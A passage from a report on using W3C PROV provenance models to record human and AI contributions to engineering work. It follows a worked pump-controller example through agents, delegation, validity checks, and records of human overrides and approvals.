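# Provenance data models for recording human and automated contributions to engineering outputs

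## What is a provenance record?

A provenance record is a structured account of the steps that produced something, what went into those steps, and who or what was responsible. In art history, the provenance of a painting covers its making and its successive owners, and it helps a buyer judge whether the work is genuine. Scientists use the word for the processing of a sample, and businesses use it for the contracts, orders and shipments behind a product, according to *What Is Provenance* from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. In engineering, a provenance record may describe the history of a drawing, a batch of parts, a test report or a piece of software.

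*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines provenance as a record of the "people, institutions, entities, and activities involved in producing, influencing, or delivering" some data or object. *Provenance XG Final Report* (Gil, Cheney and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes provenance from metadata, which is any data about data, and from trust. A file's size and creation date are both metadata, but only the creation date is provenance, because it bears on how the file came about. Trust is a judgement that someone makes based partly on provenance, and it varies with the intended use. The report also warns that a provenance record can be incomplete, mistaken or fraudulent.

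### Why engineers keep provenance

Provenance records are commonly used to trace a fault to its source. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) gives the example of a blogger, Betty, who spots what looks like an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The chart's provenance record shows that Derek, an analyst at Chart Generators Inc, combined a government agency's dataset with a list of regions, then drew the chart from the combined data. Betty finds nothing wrong with either step, so she checks the dataset and discovers that it lacks the figures for one postal area. The agency corrects the dataset and Derek draws a new chart. By comparing the two charts' creation times, the agency can also work out that the faulty one had stood for about a month.

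Another reason to keep a provenance record is to reproduce a result. Derek, for example, could produce the new chart by repeating his steps on better data. Gil and colleagues note that a record may outline a process or describe it in enough detail for somebody to repeat it exactly, and that the record can grow far larger than the thing it describes.

Engineers also keep provenance to give credit and assign responsibility. Gil and colleagues describe accountability as a use of provenance that involves assigning "credit or blame". In one of their scenarios, a fictitious company is contracted to build a website with a payment system, and the customer alleges that nobody tested it properly. To defend itself, the company has to show that at least two experts independently approved the design. Their names alone would not show independence, because both experts might have relied on the same faulty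 summary of the design, which would in effect make their approvals a single check. The record therefore has to include what each of them looked at.

A missing record can let a serious error go unnoticed. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit opening, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 at about 14,830 feet as it climbed after leaving Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traced the cause to the factory, where Boeing workers had removed four bolts to open the plug so that others could repair some rivets beside it. Company procedure required a removal record listing the parts taken out and the inspections needed after their return, but nobody created one. Somebody closed the plug without the bolts, insulation then hid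 the places where they were missing, and the inspector who signed off the area checked only the defects that had paperwork, such as the rivets.

Because the document was missing, nobody inspected the closed plug before the accident. Investigators also could not find out afterwards who had opened the plug, so they could not determine whether that person had been trained to know that a record was necessary. The NTSB blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight rather than one worker's forgetfulness. It found that the instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and had more words on when a record was unnecessary than on when it was required.

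### PROV and its three types

Removal records, laboratory notebooks and software histories all hold provenance, each in its own format. PROV is a family of standards that gives such records a common form, so that one system can export its history and another can read it. W3C convened a preparatory group in 2009, which collected 33 use cases from fields including manufacturing and engineering design, and chartered a working group in 2011 to write the standards. The twelve documents were published on 30 April 2013, and *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) describes how they fit together. Four are Recommendations, W3C's term for standards it endorses. PROV-DM defines the concepts, PROV-O and PROV-N provide ways of writing them down, and PROV-CONSTRAINTS sets rules for a valid record. W3C's *PROV*, a blog post from that spring, reports that more than 60 implementations already supported PROV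 shortly before publication. The working group closed the same year, but the specifications remain in force as stable standards, according to *PROV*, a catalogue entry by the metadata standards organisation Dublin Core.

The model has three core types. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a car, a file or an idea. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities, such as editing a file or driving a car. A PROV agent is something that has some form of responsibility for an activity, for the existence of an entity, or for what another PROV agent does. It can be a person, an organisation or a running program. The standard's term is "agent", but this report uses "PROV agent" because "agent" now also means a kind of AI software.

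Relations connect the three types. The examples in this table come from Betty's chart.

| Relation | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | an activity to an entity it drew on | combining the data used the government dataset |
| wasGeneratedBy | an entity to the activity that produced it | the chart wasGeneratedBy the drawing step |
| wasDerivedFrom | an entity to an earlier one that influenced it | the new chart wasDerivedFrom the corrected dataset |
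| wasAssociatedWith | an activity to a PROV agent with a role in it | the drawing step wasAssociatedWith Derek |
| wasAttributedTo | an entity to a PROV agent with some responsibility for it | the chart wasAttributedTo Derek |
| actedOnBehalfOf | a PROV agent to another that it represents | Derek actedOnBehalfOf Chart Generators Inc |

The relations have past-tense names because provenance concerns what happened, not what may or should happen. Read as arrows, they point backwards in time, from a result to its causes. Attributing the chart to Derek is shorthand for stating that some activity generated the chart and that Derek was associated with that activity, without specifying the activity. This is convenient when the steps are unknown or unimportant, but it omits detail that an investigator may later want.

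Because PROV defines an entity as having "fixed aspects", one object in the everyday sense can be several entities. Moreau and Missier give the example of a drive from Boston to Cambridge, which uses the entity "car in Boston" and generates the entity "car in Cambridge", although there is only one car. In the same way, two revisions of one file are two entities because each has its own fixed content. If they shared a single entity, a test run on the old content would appear to be a test of the new. A record can still include the file that continues across revisions. PROV treats it as a third, more general entity and connects each revision to it with the relation specializationOf.

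An activity can use an entity without its output being derived from that entity. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. Making the picture used that paint, but people would not normally regard the picture as derived from it. One entity derives from another only if some activity used the earlier one, some activity generated the later one, and the earlier one had some influence on the result. PROV contains no test for that influence and leaves the judgment to whoever writes the record. In software, a program can automatically log every file that a process opens, which is enough to record use, but the log does not show whether an opened file affected the output.

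### A worked example: the pump controller

Suppose a company writes the software that controls an industrial pump, and a line in one of its files limits the pressure to 6.0 bar. The company keeps the software in Git, which stores successive versions of a project. Each stored version is a commit, which holds a snapshot of the files, an author, a committer, a date and a reference to any commit that came directly before it. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its content, so different content gets a different hash. In this example, revision r0 is the version with the 6.0 bar limit.

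Ana, an engineer, wants a higher limit and gives the job to a coding agent. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, and a coding agent is one that writes and changes code. Ana's agent sets the limit to 8.0 bar on a separate branch, or line of development, which makes revision r1. It then opens a pull request. *About pull requests*, from the code-hosting site GitHub, describes a pull request as a proposal to merge changes, that is, to bring them from one branch into another, with a place to discuss and review them first.

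Ana considers 8.0 bar too high and changes it to 7.5, creating revision r2. Automated tests pass on r2, and a second engineer, Ben, reviews and approves it. The company requires this approval through branch protection, a set of rules that must be met before anyone can merge into an important branch. The rules can require a certain number of approving reviews, successful tests, or commits with a digital signature. By default, they do not apply to the repository's administrators, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. A digital signature is a value computed from content with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that content. After the merge, a deployment program installs r2 on the pump's controller.

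Sorted into PROV's three types, the case looks like this:

| Type | Items in the pump case |
|---|---|
| Entity | Ana's request; revisions r0, r1 and r2; the test report; Ben's approval document; the copy of r2 on the controller |
| Activity | writing r1; editing r1 into r2; testing; reviewing; deploying |
| PROV agent | Ana; Ben; the coding agent; the test program; the deployment program; the company |

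The loose term "Ben's approval" covers all three rows. Ben is a PROV agent, his review is an activity, and the resulting document is an entity with its own history. The copy of r2 on the controller is listed separately, like the car in Cambridge, because it is the same software in a different location and something could go wrong during the transfer.

Suppose a seal on the pump fails at 7.4 bar, and an investigator wants to know how the limit came to be set higher than that. Many systems store a "last modified by" field with each file. In the company's repository, the field would correctly name Ana but omit the coding agent's proposal, the tests and Ben. On the controller, it would probably name the account of the deployment program, which had no part in choosing the limit. The field holds only one name, and each change overwrites the previous one.

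A plain log is better, since it keeps every event in order: the coding agent saved the file, Ana saved the file, the tests passed, Ben approved, the deployment finished. But the entries aren't linked, so the investigator cannot tell from the log alone whether the tests ran on 8.0 bar or 7.5 bar, which value Ben saw, or whether the coding agent was working for Ana. Inferring these facts from the order of events can give wrong answers. If the tests began on r1 just before Ana saved r2, the line "tests passed" appears after her edit but refers to the old value. Times can also mean different things in different systems. In the contract scenario from Gil and colleagues, the developers' records show the experts' go-ahead arriving before the experts' own records show them giving it. The customer suspects tampering, while the company suspects that one side logged the receipt of the report and the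 other logged the acknowledgement of that receipt.

A provenance record replaces guesses from timing with explicit links. In PROV-N, the notation meant for human readers, four of them are:

```
wasDerivedFrom(r2, r1)
wasGeneratedBy(r2, editing)
wasAssociatedWith(editing, Ana)
used(testing, r2)
```

These lines show that the value of 7.5 bar came from an edit to the coding agent's proposal, that Ana had a role in that edit, and that the tests ran on the result, but only if the person or program that wrote them recorded the facts correctly.

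PROV also allows incomplete records. Gil and Miles count the ability to express partial provenance among the model's strengths, and in their example Chart Generators Inc leaves out the software it used to make the chart. A record of the pump change that attributed r2 to Ana and omitted the coding agent would still be valid PROV.

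## How does PROV assign responsibility to people, software and organisations?

The PROV working group deliberately defined an agent by responsibility rather than by cause. Gil (2011), writing to the group on behalf of a few of its members, argued against words such as "causing" and "enabling" because any input to an activity also causes or enables something. A data file used as input to an activity is therefore an entity and not an agent, as is a person's file that an activity merely reads as data. Software can be an agent. If Word crashes a laptop, people say that Word was responsible, and if an online service draws money from a buyer's bank account, both the service and the company behind it bear some responsibility.

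### The three kinds of PROV agent

Moreau and Missier name three kinds of PROV agent, Person, SoftwareAgent and Organization, and acknowledge that others exist. In the pump example, Ana and Ben are Persons, the company is an Organization, and the coding agent, the test program and the deployment program are SoftwareAgents. The writer of a record gives the kind in an attribute called prov:type:

```
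agent(Ana, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(coder, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(build7)
```

The last line is valid too, because the attribute is optional. The name build7 could belong to an engineer's account, a script, or a login that both use. A valid record can therefore list a PROV agent for every step without showing whether a human took part in any of them.

A formatting mistake can have the same effect. The documentation of prov, a Python library for writing PROV records, warns that the kind must be a qualified name, meaning a name tied to PROV's own vocabulary. If a programmer supplies the plain text "prov:Person" instead, the library stores it as ordinary text, and a program searching for Persons would miss Ana even though a human reader would take her for a person.

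Gil's group wanted PROV's three kinds of agent (Person, Organization and SoftwareAgent) to be mutually exclusive. The validity rules in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) don't enforce this, so a record that labels the same agent as both a Person and a SoftwareAgent is still valid. The *Provenance Vocabulary Core Ontology Specification* is stricter and does not allow anything to be both a human and a non-human agent. It defines an older vocabulary that its maintainers later rebuilt on PROV. However, its "human" class includes organisations and groups, so the label does not show that an individual acted.

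### Attribution and association

Attribution, as in `wasAttributedTo(r2, Ana)`, is shorthand for an association between the agent and whatever activity generated the entity, and the rules of Cheney and colleagues expand it that way. Ben's review did not generate r2, so attributing r2 to him would wrongly imply that he helped to make it. The record can attribute his approval document to him instead.

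PROV has no reverse rule that attributes an output to an agent because the agent was associated with the activity that produced it. For example, a record might associate a system administrator with the editing of r2 because she kept the server running, but that does not make r2 her work. Some of W3C's own explanations are looser. *PROV-O* (Lebo, Sahoo and McGuinness, 2013) attributes the crime chart to Derek because he was associated with the steps that made it. Gil and Miles suggest that a program might also attribute the chart to Derek's employer, since he acted on its behalf. The standard includes neither inference, and a program that applied them would add credit or blame that nobody had recorded.

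An association can also include a role and a plan. A role is the function that the PROV agent had in the activity, such as "editor". PROV supplies no list of roles, so two companies that want to compare records have to agree on their terms first. A plan is an entity that sets out the steps a PROV agent intended to follow, such as a recipe or a workflow. Moreau and Missier illustrate both with the run of an automated workflow that has an operator and a designer. Slightly simplified, their record is:

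```
wasAssociatedWith(run, operator, -, [prov:role="loggedInUser"])
wasAssociatedWith(run, designer, workflow, [prov:role="designer"])
```

The dash means the record gives no plan for the operator. If the run produces a wrong result, an investigator can use these roles to decide what to check first. The operator might have run the workflow on the wrong data, or the designer might have put the wrong steps in it. Without the roles, the two lines would show only that two PROV agents had some responsibility for the run. The designer need not have been present during the run. Gil lists ordering an activity, designing it, pressing the button to start it and running it as different ways of being associated with it.

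Because a plan is an entity, a record can include its history, such as who wrote the workflow and which earlier version it came from. The plan describes what somebody intended, which may differ from what happened. In the pump example, Ana's request could serve as the coding agent's plan for writing r1. If she had asked for a limit of "no more than 7.5 bar", comparing the plan with r1 would show that the coding agent had departed from her request. Moreau and Missier mention this kind of check as one reason to record plans.

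PROV also allows an association with a plan but no named PROV agent. This means that an agent existed but the writer did not specify it. A deployment record could therefore identify the exact script that ran without revealing who or what ran it. A missing plan is more ambiguous because it can mean either that there was no plan or that nobody identified it.

### Delegation

When one PROV agent acts on behalf of another, the agent that delegates keeps some responsibility for the outcome. Moreau and Missier give the example of a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for the head of a department, who acts for a university. They treat all four as responsible in some way, but "do not say explicitly who bears responsibility and to what degree".

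That sentence comes almost unchanged from Gil's message, which also gives the reasoning. When a programmer starts a workflow for a researcher, the identity of the researcher who gave the instruction matters a great deal, even if it may not matter which programmer clicked the button. Gil's group wanted records to capture this difference. It also thought that degrees of responsibility and intent were hard to define, and that making people comfortable stating them would be harder still. It therefore proposed a "much milder version of responsibility", in which a record shows only that one PROV agent acted for another. Anyone who needed to represent legal responsibility could add it as an extension.

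Lebo and colleagues describe delegation as expressing "the accountability of an agent towards another agent". Accountability here has a limited meaning, because the relation does not identify anyone who must explain a decision or face consequences for it.

Delegation does not require an instruction. Moreau and Missier allow a PROV agent to appoint itself as a representative, and their definition covers "altruistic initiative" as well as contracts. A record that the coding agent acted on Ana's behalf therefore doesn't prove that she asked it to do anything. A reply to Gil's proposal, which suggested the name actedOnBehalfOf, raised the related question of how a record could include the task order that made one agent work for another. In the finished standard, the relation wasStartedBy can link an activity to an entity that triggered it. The pump record could use this relation to link the writing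 of r1 to Ana's request, and attribute the request to Ana.

Delegation also has a consequence that the writer of a record may not expect. Suppose the company sets up its deployment program to log every installation as done on behalf of whoever approved the revision:

```
actedOnBehalfOf(deployer, Ben, deploying)
```

From this one line, the rules of Cheney and colleagues infer two more:

```
wasAssociatedWith(deploying, deployer)
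wasAssociatedWith(deploying, Ben)
```

The inferred line associates Ben with the installation even if he approved r2 on Friday and was asleep when the program installed it on Sunday. This is consistent with PROV's definitions, because an association means only that someone has some responsibility for an activity, and the delegating party keeps some. But a reader could wrongly take the line as evidence that Ben did something during the installation. The line contains no role, so it looks the same as one written by someone who watched Ben supervise the installation and left out his role.

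Leaving out the activity does not avoid the problem. If the record contains only `actedOnBehalfOf(deployer, Ben)`, the rules imply that some unknown activity existed and that both the deployer and Ben were associated with it.

Software does not have to apply these inferences, so two tools that comply with the standard can give different answers. A tool that reads only the written delegation line would find nobody associated with the deployment, while one that applies the inferences would find the program and Ben. The company could avoid the confusion by recording that the program acted on the company's behalf and by recording Ben's review as a separate activity.

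The same inference applies to Ana. If the coding agent acted on her behalf in writing r1, she is associated with the revision that set the limit to 8.0 bar. This is partly fair, because she asked for a higher limit, but the coding agent chose 8.0 and she rejected it. To show this, the record needs separate activities for writing r1 and for editing it into r2, with a role for Ana in each.

### An AI system as PROV agent or entity

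PROV has no test for whether a program is an agent or only an entity that an activity used, and W3C's documents treat very similar programs differently. Moreau and Missier present a grammar checker as an agent in the preparation of a document, whereas Gil and Miles list a spellchecker as an entity. An AI system can be an agent, an entity or both at once. The table shows three valid ways to record how the coding agent wrote r1.

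| The coding agent as | Main lines in the record | What the record implies about responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| SoftwareAgent | `wasAssociatedWith(writing, coder)` | The program bears some responsibility; the record names no person |
| Entity | `used(writing, coder)` and `wasAssociatedWith(writing, Ana)` | Ana bears some responsibility; the program was an input, like a template |
| Both | `agent(coder)`, `entity(coder)` and `wasAssociatedWith(writing, coder)` | The program bears some responsibility, and the record can also trace where the program came from |

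Treating the coding agent as a SoftwareAgent makes its part in the work easy to find. But a formally complete record can still have a program as its only responsible party, and nobody can question or discipline a program as they could an employee. Adding a delegation to Ana or the company brings a person or an organisation into the record, with the consequences described above.

If the coding agent appears only as an entity, responsibility rests with Ana, as it would if she had used a calculator. This suits a tool that does exactly what its user tells it to, but it suits the pump case badly, because the coding agent chose 8.0 bar and the record would suggest that Ana had chosen that value with the help of software. Anyone who searched the company's records for SoftwareAgents to find where AI had been used would also miss r1.

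Declaring the coding agent as both a PROV agent and a PROV entity allows the record to include its vendor and version history, as Moreau and Missier suggest for software in general. If its proposals became worse after an update, an investigator could then identify the revisions that came from the new version. Gil and Miles note that the writer must make both declarations explicitly.

PROV defines a SoftwareAgent as running software, so a stored AI model, which is a large file of numbers produced by training, doesn't qualify until something runs it. A detailed record can treat the model file as an entity that the activity used and the running coding agent as the SoftwareAgent. Recording them separately helps when several products run the same model, because a fault might lie in the model or in the software around it. PROV also allows a run of the coding agent to be both a PROV agent and an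 activity, though nothing can be both an entity and an activity. Some extensions of PROV add classes specifically for AI agents.

The person or company that writes the record chooses whether an AI system appears as a tool or as a PROV agent, and either record would be valid. The writer may have an interest in the choice. A supplier that wants to advertise human control could record its AI system as a tool, and an engineer who wants to avoid blame could record it as an agent.

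### Bundles: who wrote the record?

The prov documentation stresses that PROV captures somebody's account of what happened, and that two people's conflicting accounts of the same thing can both be valid PROV. A reader therefore needs to know whose account it is. PROV provides bundles for this purpose. A bundle is a named set of provenance statements that is itself an entity. It can have a creation time, be attributed to a PROV agent, and be derived from earlier bundles. W3C calls this provenance of provenance.

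Moreau and Missier give an example with two versions of a report. Bob observed the creation of version 1 and describes it in his bundle. Alice observed the creation of version 2 from version 1 and describes that in hers. A program then merges their statements into a third bundle, which is recorded as attributed to the program and derived from the other two. A reader who doubts that version 2 came from version 1 can trace the claim back to Alice's bundle and ask her about it.

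Software often writes a bundle, even when the bundle describes a person's actions. In an example from Lebo and colleagues, Derek publishes a blog post with an editing program. The program tracks what he does, records that he started and ended the publishing activity, and produces a bundle attributed to itself. In the pump case, the code-hosting site could write a bundle about Ben's review, and the deployment program could write another about the installation. If the deployment program also records Ben's approval in its bundle, that record deserves less weight than the one from the site where he clicked the button, because the deployment program either copied the information or assumed it from its settings.

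Gil and Miles suggest that Betty, the blogger, could show that she stands by the provenance of a blog post by putting it in a bundle and naming herself as the bundle's creator. But this attribution is itself only a statement, and anyone could write a bundle about the pump and attribute it to Ben. To check that it came from him, a reader would need something from outside PROV, such as a digital signature.

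### What a validity check can find

Cheney and colleagues recommend that software check records for validity but don't require it. Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides designed an online service, ProvValidator, that does so. The check applies the inferences and then looks for contradictions in the result. These are some faults that the pump record might contain:

| Fault | Does the check find it? |
|---|---|
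| The testing step "used" the editing step, which is an activity and not an entity | Yes |
| r1 derives from r2, and r2 derives from r1 | Yes |
| The deployment has two different start times | Yes |
| According to its timestamps, the deployment ended an hour before it started | No |
| Ben is both a Person and a SoftwareAgent | No |
| The coding agent is missing | No |
| The record describes a review by Ben that never took place | No |

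PROV's rules require every activity to start before it ends, but they base the order of events on the links between them and ignore clock times. Cheney and colleagues chose this approach because records from different systems may rely on clocks that disagree or on different time zones. An activity whose recorded end time precedes its start time therefore passes the check, though a tool may still warn its user. It rejects two derivations that form a loop, because they are impossible on any clock.

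A program also checks each bundle separately. *Provenance Working Group*, W3C's list of the group's publications, calls bundles "islands of provenance descriptions". If the code-hosting site's bundle has the deployment starting at 10:00 and the deployment program's bundle has it starting at 11:00, a file containing both is valid. The check finds the contradiction only if somebody merges the two into one bundle and runs it again.

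False statements pass validation as long as they are consistent with each other. For example, an invented review by Ben, with an invented document and a plausible place in the sequence, would pass because it contradicts nothing else in the record. Cheney and colleagues note that "valid" in their sense is close to what logicians call consistent, and Cheney (2013) sets out the underlying logic in a companion note.

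Omissions pass the check for a different reason. The rules treat missing information as unknown. If a record declares r1 but doesn't state its origin, the rules imply that some activity generated it but do not require the record to identify that activity, so the check does not report that the coding agent is missing. A company that wants every PROV agent to have a stated kind, or every deployment to have a named reviewer, has to write those checks itself.

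## How can a record separate automated execution from human approval and override?

A record can separate a person's decision from automated work by treating proposing, testing, deciding and executing as four activities, each with its own PROV agent. The decision produces an approval entity, and the execution uses both that approval and the revision it installs. In the pump case, the coding agent proposes, the test program tests, Ben decides and the deployment program executes. If the record instead had a single activity, "releasing r2", associated with both Ben and the deployment program, a reader couldn't tell which of them had judged 7.5 bar acceptable.

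PROV has no class for approvals, so this pattern is a convention built from the standard's general parts. *LLMography* (2026), a proposal for documenting conversations between people and AI systems, makes a similar point about general provenance models: they do not directly specify how to represent accepted suggestions, rejected alternatives or human validation. Approvals do appear in the standard's examples. In one, Moreau and Missier describe an editing activity that ended after an approval:

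```
entity(e1, [prov:type="approval document"])
activity(a1, [prov:type="Editing"])
wasEndedBy(a1, e1, -, -)
```

This suits a document that stays open for changes until somebody signs it off. But "approval document" is just a label the writer chose, and the lines identify neither the approver nor the version approved. Another example, closer to the pump case, is a record that W3C could keep so that auditors can check its publishing process. It covers two versions of a document, the policy under which W3C published them, and the requests required before publication.

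### The pump change in full

The record below follows the notation in W3C's *PROV-N* (2013), but omits the opening lines that declare prefixes and some of the dashes that stand for missing values. PROV defines the names beginning with "prov:" but not those beginning with "ex:", which are the company's own. An outside reader would need the company's definitions of them.

The record starts with the PROV agents and their kinds, so that a program can later pick out the decisions that people made:

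```
agent(Ana, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(Ben, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(company, [prov:type='prov:Organization'])
agent(coder, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(tester, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(deployer, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
```

Next comes the coding agent's draft:

```
entity(r0, [prov:type='ex:Software', ex:limit="6.0 bar"])
entity(r1, [prov:type='ex:Software', ex:limit="8.0 bar"])
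entity(request, [prov:type='prov:Plan'])
wasAttributedTo(request, Ana)
activity(writing)
wasStartedBy(writing, request, -, -)
used(writing, request)
used(writing, r0)
wasGeneratedBy(r1, writing)
wasDerivedFrom(r1, r0, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
wasAssociatedWith(writing, coder, request, [prov:role="proposer"])
wasAssociatedWith(writing, Ana, -, [prov:role="requester"])
actedOnBehalfOf(coder, Ana, writing)
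```

The two entity lines for r0 and r1 give the pressure limit in each. Ana's request has both a wasStartedBy line and a used line because it started the writing of r1 and the coding agent also read it. These are independent facts in PROV, since something can start an activity without being an input to it, as a bang starts a race. The derivation has the type prov:Revision, which means r1 keeps substantial content from r0. The last three lines record the coding agent as the proposer and Ana as the requester, and show that the coding agent worked for her.

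Ana's override is a separate activity with a different PROV agent:

```
entity(r2, [prov:type='ex:Software', ex:limit="7.5 bar"])
entity(override, [ex:decision="override", ex:rejects='r1',
                  ex:reason="8.0 bar is too high"])
activity(editing)
used(editing, r1)
wasGeneratedBy(r2, editing)
wasGeneratedBy(override, editing)
wasDerivedFrom(r2, r1, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
wasAssociatedWith(editing, Ana, -, [prov:role="editor"])
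```

Her edit used r1 and generated both the new revision, r2, and an "override" entity containing her decision and her reason for it. The record keeps the coding agent's value of 8.0 bar alongside her 7.5 bar. If she had discarded r1 and started again from r0, r2 would derive from r0, and r1 would appear here only as the proposal she rejected.

An override record is more useful if someone can check that the person's edit accounts for the whole difference between the two revisions. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of recording human approvals in AI workflows that stores hashes of the content before each edit, the change itself and the result. Applying the change to the old content must produce exactly the new content. If the coding agent had also altered a second file between r1 and r2, Ana's recorded change would not produce r2 and the check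 would fail.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for work shared by people and AI agents, adds an optional flag to the override. The flag is true if the person only refined how the AI agent expressed a decision, and false if the person substituted a different decision. Many refinements suggest that the AI agent decides well but words things badly, while many substitutions suggest poor judgement. Ana's edit shows that the flag can be hard to set, because she kept the decision to raise the limit but replaced the value. In CHAP, an override also counts as the person's approval of the edited version. The pump company requires a second engineer to approve changes, so its record keeps Ana's edit separate from Ben's approval.

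The test lines are short:

```
entity(testReport, [ex:result="passed"])
activity(testing)
used(testing, r2)
wasGeneratedBy(testReport, testing)
wasAssociatedWith(testing, tester)
```

The test program ran on r2 and produced a report, so the pass does not count for r1 or for any later revision. Then Ben decides:

```
entity(reviewPolicy, [prov:type='prov:Plan', ex:version="3"])
entity(approval, [prov:type='ex:Approval', ex:decision="approve",
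                  ex:approves='r2', ex:reason="seal rated to 8 bar"])
activity(reviewing)
used(reviewing, r0)
used(reviewing, r2)
used(reviewing, testReport)
wasGeneratedBy(approval, reviewing, 2026-03-06T15:20:00)
wasAttributedTo(approval, Ben)
wasAssociatedWith(reviewing, Ben, reviewPolicy, [prov:role="approver"])
```

The used lines list what Ben had in front of him: the old revision for comparison, the new revision and the test report. The attribute ex:approves identifies which revision he approved, since the used lines list both. The generation line gives the time of the approval, and the attribution assigns it to him. The last line names version 3 of the review policy as his plan, so that an investigator can judge his decision by the rules in force that day. His stated reason would also help after the seal failed at 7.4 bar, because the investigator could start by asking where the 8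 bar rating came from.

PROV's definition of an entity rules out replacing the approval entity with an attribute on r2 such as "status: approved", though that would be shorter. According to Cheney and colleagues, an entity's attributes describe it for its whole lifetime, and r2 existed before Ben approved it.

The final part covers the installation:

```
entity(installed)
activity(deploying, 2026-03-08T02:00:00, 2026-03-08T02:04:00,
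         [prov:type='ex:Installation'])
used(deploying, r2)
used(deploying, approval)
wasGeneratedBy(installed, deploying)
wasDerivedFrom(installed, r2)
wasAssociatedWith(deploying, deployer)
actedOnBehalfOf(deployer, company, deploying)
```

The deployment program used r2 and the approval, but the installed copy derives only from r2, because the approval permitted the installation without contributing content. The program acted for the company, not Ben, so PROV's delegation rule does not associate him with the installation. The line `used(deploying, approval)` is true only if the program consulted the approval. Whether the program checks the approval before it acts depends on its design, not on the record. The merge into the main branch is also an execution step, and a complete record would describe it in the same form.

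### Rejected, withdrawn and expired

Once Ana has rejected r1, the company should record it as rejected, as the override entity does, rather than as "invalidated". PROV uses "invalidated" for the start of an entity's destruction, cessation or expiry, and Moreau and Missier give the examples of soup that somebody ate and a Picasso lost in a plane crash. Revision r1 is still in Git, where anyone can read, test or install it. PROV also places every use of an entity before its invalidation. If the deployment program installed r1 by mistake a week later, a record in which Ana's edit invalidated r1 would imply that the installation happened before her edit.

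*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of schemes for recording AI agents' work, includes a relation called INVALIDATE and notes that its meaning is stronger than in PROV. A company that converts records from such schemes to PROV should check each use of the word.

Invalidation does fit an approval that Ben withdraws. Moreau and Missier's examples include a voucher for a free beer, which still exists after happy hour but is no longer valid. If Ben learned on Saturday that the seal's rating was wrong, the record could add:

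```
specializationOf(approval, approvalFile)
activity(withdrawing)
wasInvalidatedBy(approval, withdrawing, 2026-03-07T09:00:00)
wasAssociatedWith(withdrawing, Ben, -, [prov:role="approver"])
```

The specializationOf line separates the approval, which has ended, from the file that documents it, which the company keeps. Without this line, an auditor who read the withdrawn approval a year later would be using an entity that was no longer available. Sunday's installation could not use the withdrawn approval either, so a record showing that it did would deserve investigation.

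The voucher example also shows how to record approvals that end without being revoked. If Ben's approval lasts for 30 days, the record can give the time of invalidation and omit the activity, as Moreau and Missier do when the voucher expires at the end of happy hour. If the approval covers only one installation, the deployment both uses and invalidates it, as a customer does by redeeming the voucher.

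### What a decision record needs

Ben's approval is a simple case because he both made the decision and clicked the button before the installation. A record needs eight fields to distinguish it from more complex cases. The table shows where the pump record holds these fields and compares them with the human record in *ANASSA* (Papantoniou and Hilton, 2026), a design for systems of AI agents that work with geographic data.

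| Field | Pump record | ANASSA's human record |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | attribute of the approval | decision, with an optional modification |
| Decider | attribution of the approval; role in the review | approver's identity or role |
| Submitter | the same as the decider, unless another activity submits the decision | not listed |
| Authority | the policy, as the plan for the review | not listed; the wider provenance record includes policy decisions |
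| Revision | ex:approves | revision of the task graph |
| Evidence shown | entities that the review used | evidence viewed |
| Time | generation time of the approval | timestamp |
| Reason | attribute of the approval | not listed |

ANASSA's record would be enough for most reviews, but it doesn't include a separate submitter or a reason. Its revision field also refers to a task graph, which is a plan of the steps that the AI agents will take. The approver therefore authorises a plan, whereas Ben approves a finished revision. A person who approves a plan to "raise the limit and run the tests" has not necessarily seen the number 7.5. A company that uses both kinds of approval needs to record which kind was given.

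Readers can also infer too much from the evidence field. Software can log that it displayed the test report to Ben, but not that he read it. Shahid and colleagues state that their protocol does not protect against a person who approves without reading.

This table lists seven harder cases and the fields that distinguish each from Ben's approval:

| Case | What differs |
|---|---|
| Rejection | The decision is "reject", and the reason explains what is wrong |
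| Approval with a condition | The decision includes the condition, and further evidence shows whether somebody met it |
| Approval by a standing rule | The decider is a program, and the authority is one version of the rule |
| Consent after a timeout | The decision is "no objection", the decider is a program, and the time is the deadline |
| AI agent submits a person's decision | The decider and the submitter are different PROV agents |
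| Emergency change approved afterwards | The approval is later than the installation, and the authority for the installation is an emergency procedure |
| Override after execution | The decision is "revert", it concerns the installed copy, and the reason explains what prompted it |

### Rejections and conditions

If Ben rejects r2, the review has the same structure as before, but its output is a rejection and no installation uses it. He could also abstain, for example because he knows too little about seals. Shahid and colleagues distinguish an abstention from silence, a timeout and a failure because it is a deliberate statement that this person should not decide. The company would respond to a rejection by changing r2 and to an abstention by finding another reviewer, so recording both as "not approved" would hide which response is needed.

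Suppose instead that Ben approves r2 on the condition that the pump first runs for an hour at 7.5 bar on a test bench. The bench run is another activity, with its own PROV agent and its own report, and the deployment should use r2, the conditional approval and the bench report. If the record contained only the word "approved", nobody could tell later that the approval had depended on a test. A condition that changes the software, such as "approved if you lower it to 7.0", would lead to a new revision, r3, which has a different hash and which Ben has not seen. The company should record that condition as a request for changes, followed by a fresh review.

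### Rules and timeouts

Many companies let low-risk changes through without a review. *ANASSA* (2026), the framework paper that Papantoniou and Hilton build on, requires systems to distinguish actions that policy permits an AI agent to take alone from decisions that need explicit human authorisation. In Papantoniou and Hilton's synthetic worked example, a planned analysis of flood warnings goes ahead under "policy P-07" with no human decision, and the record names the policy.

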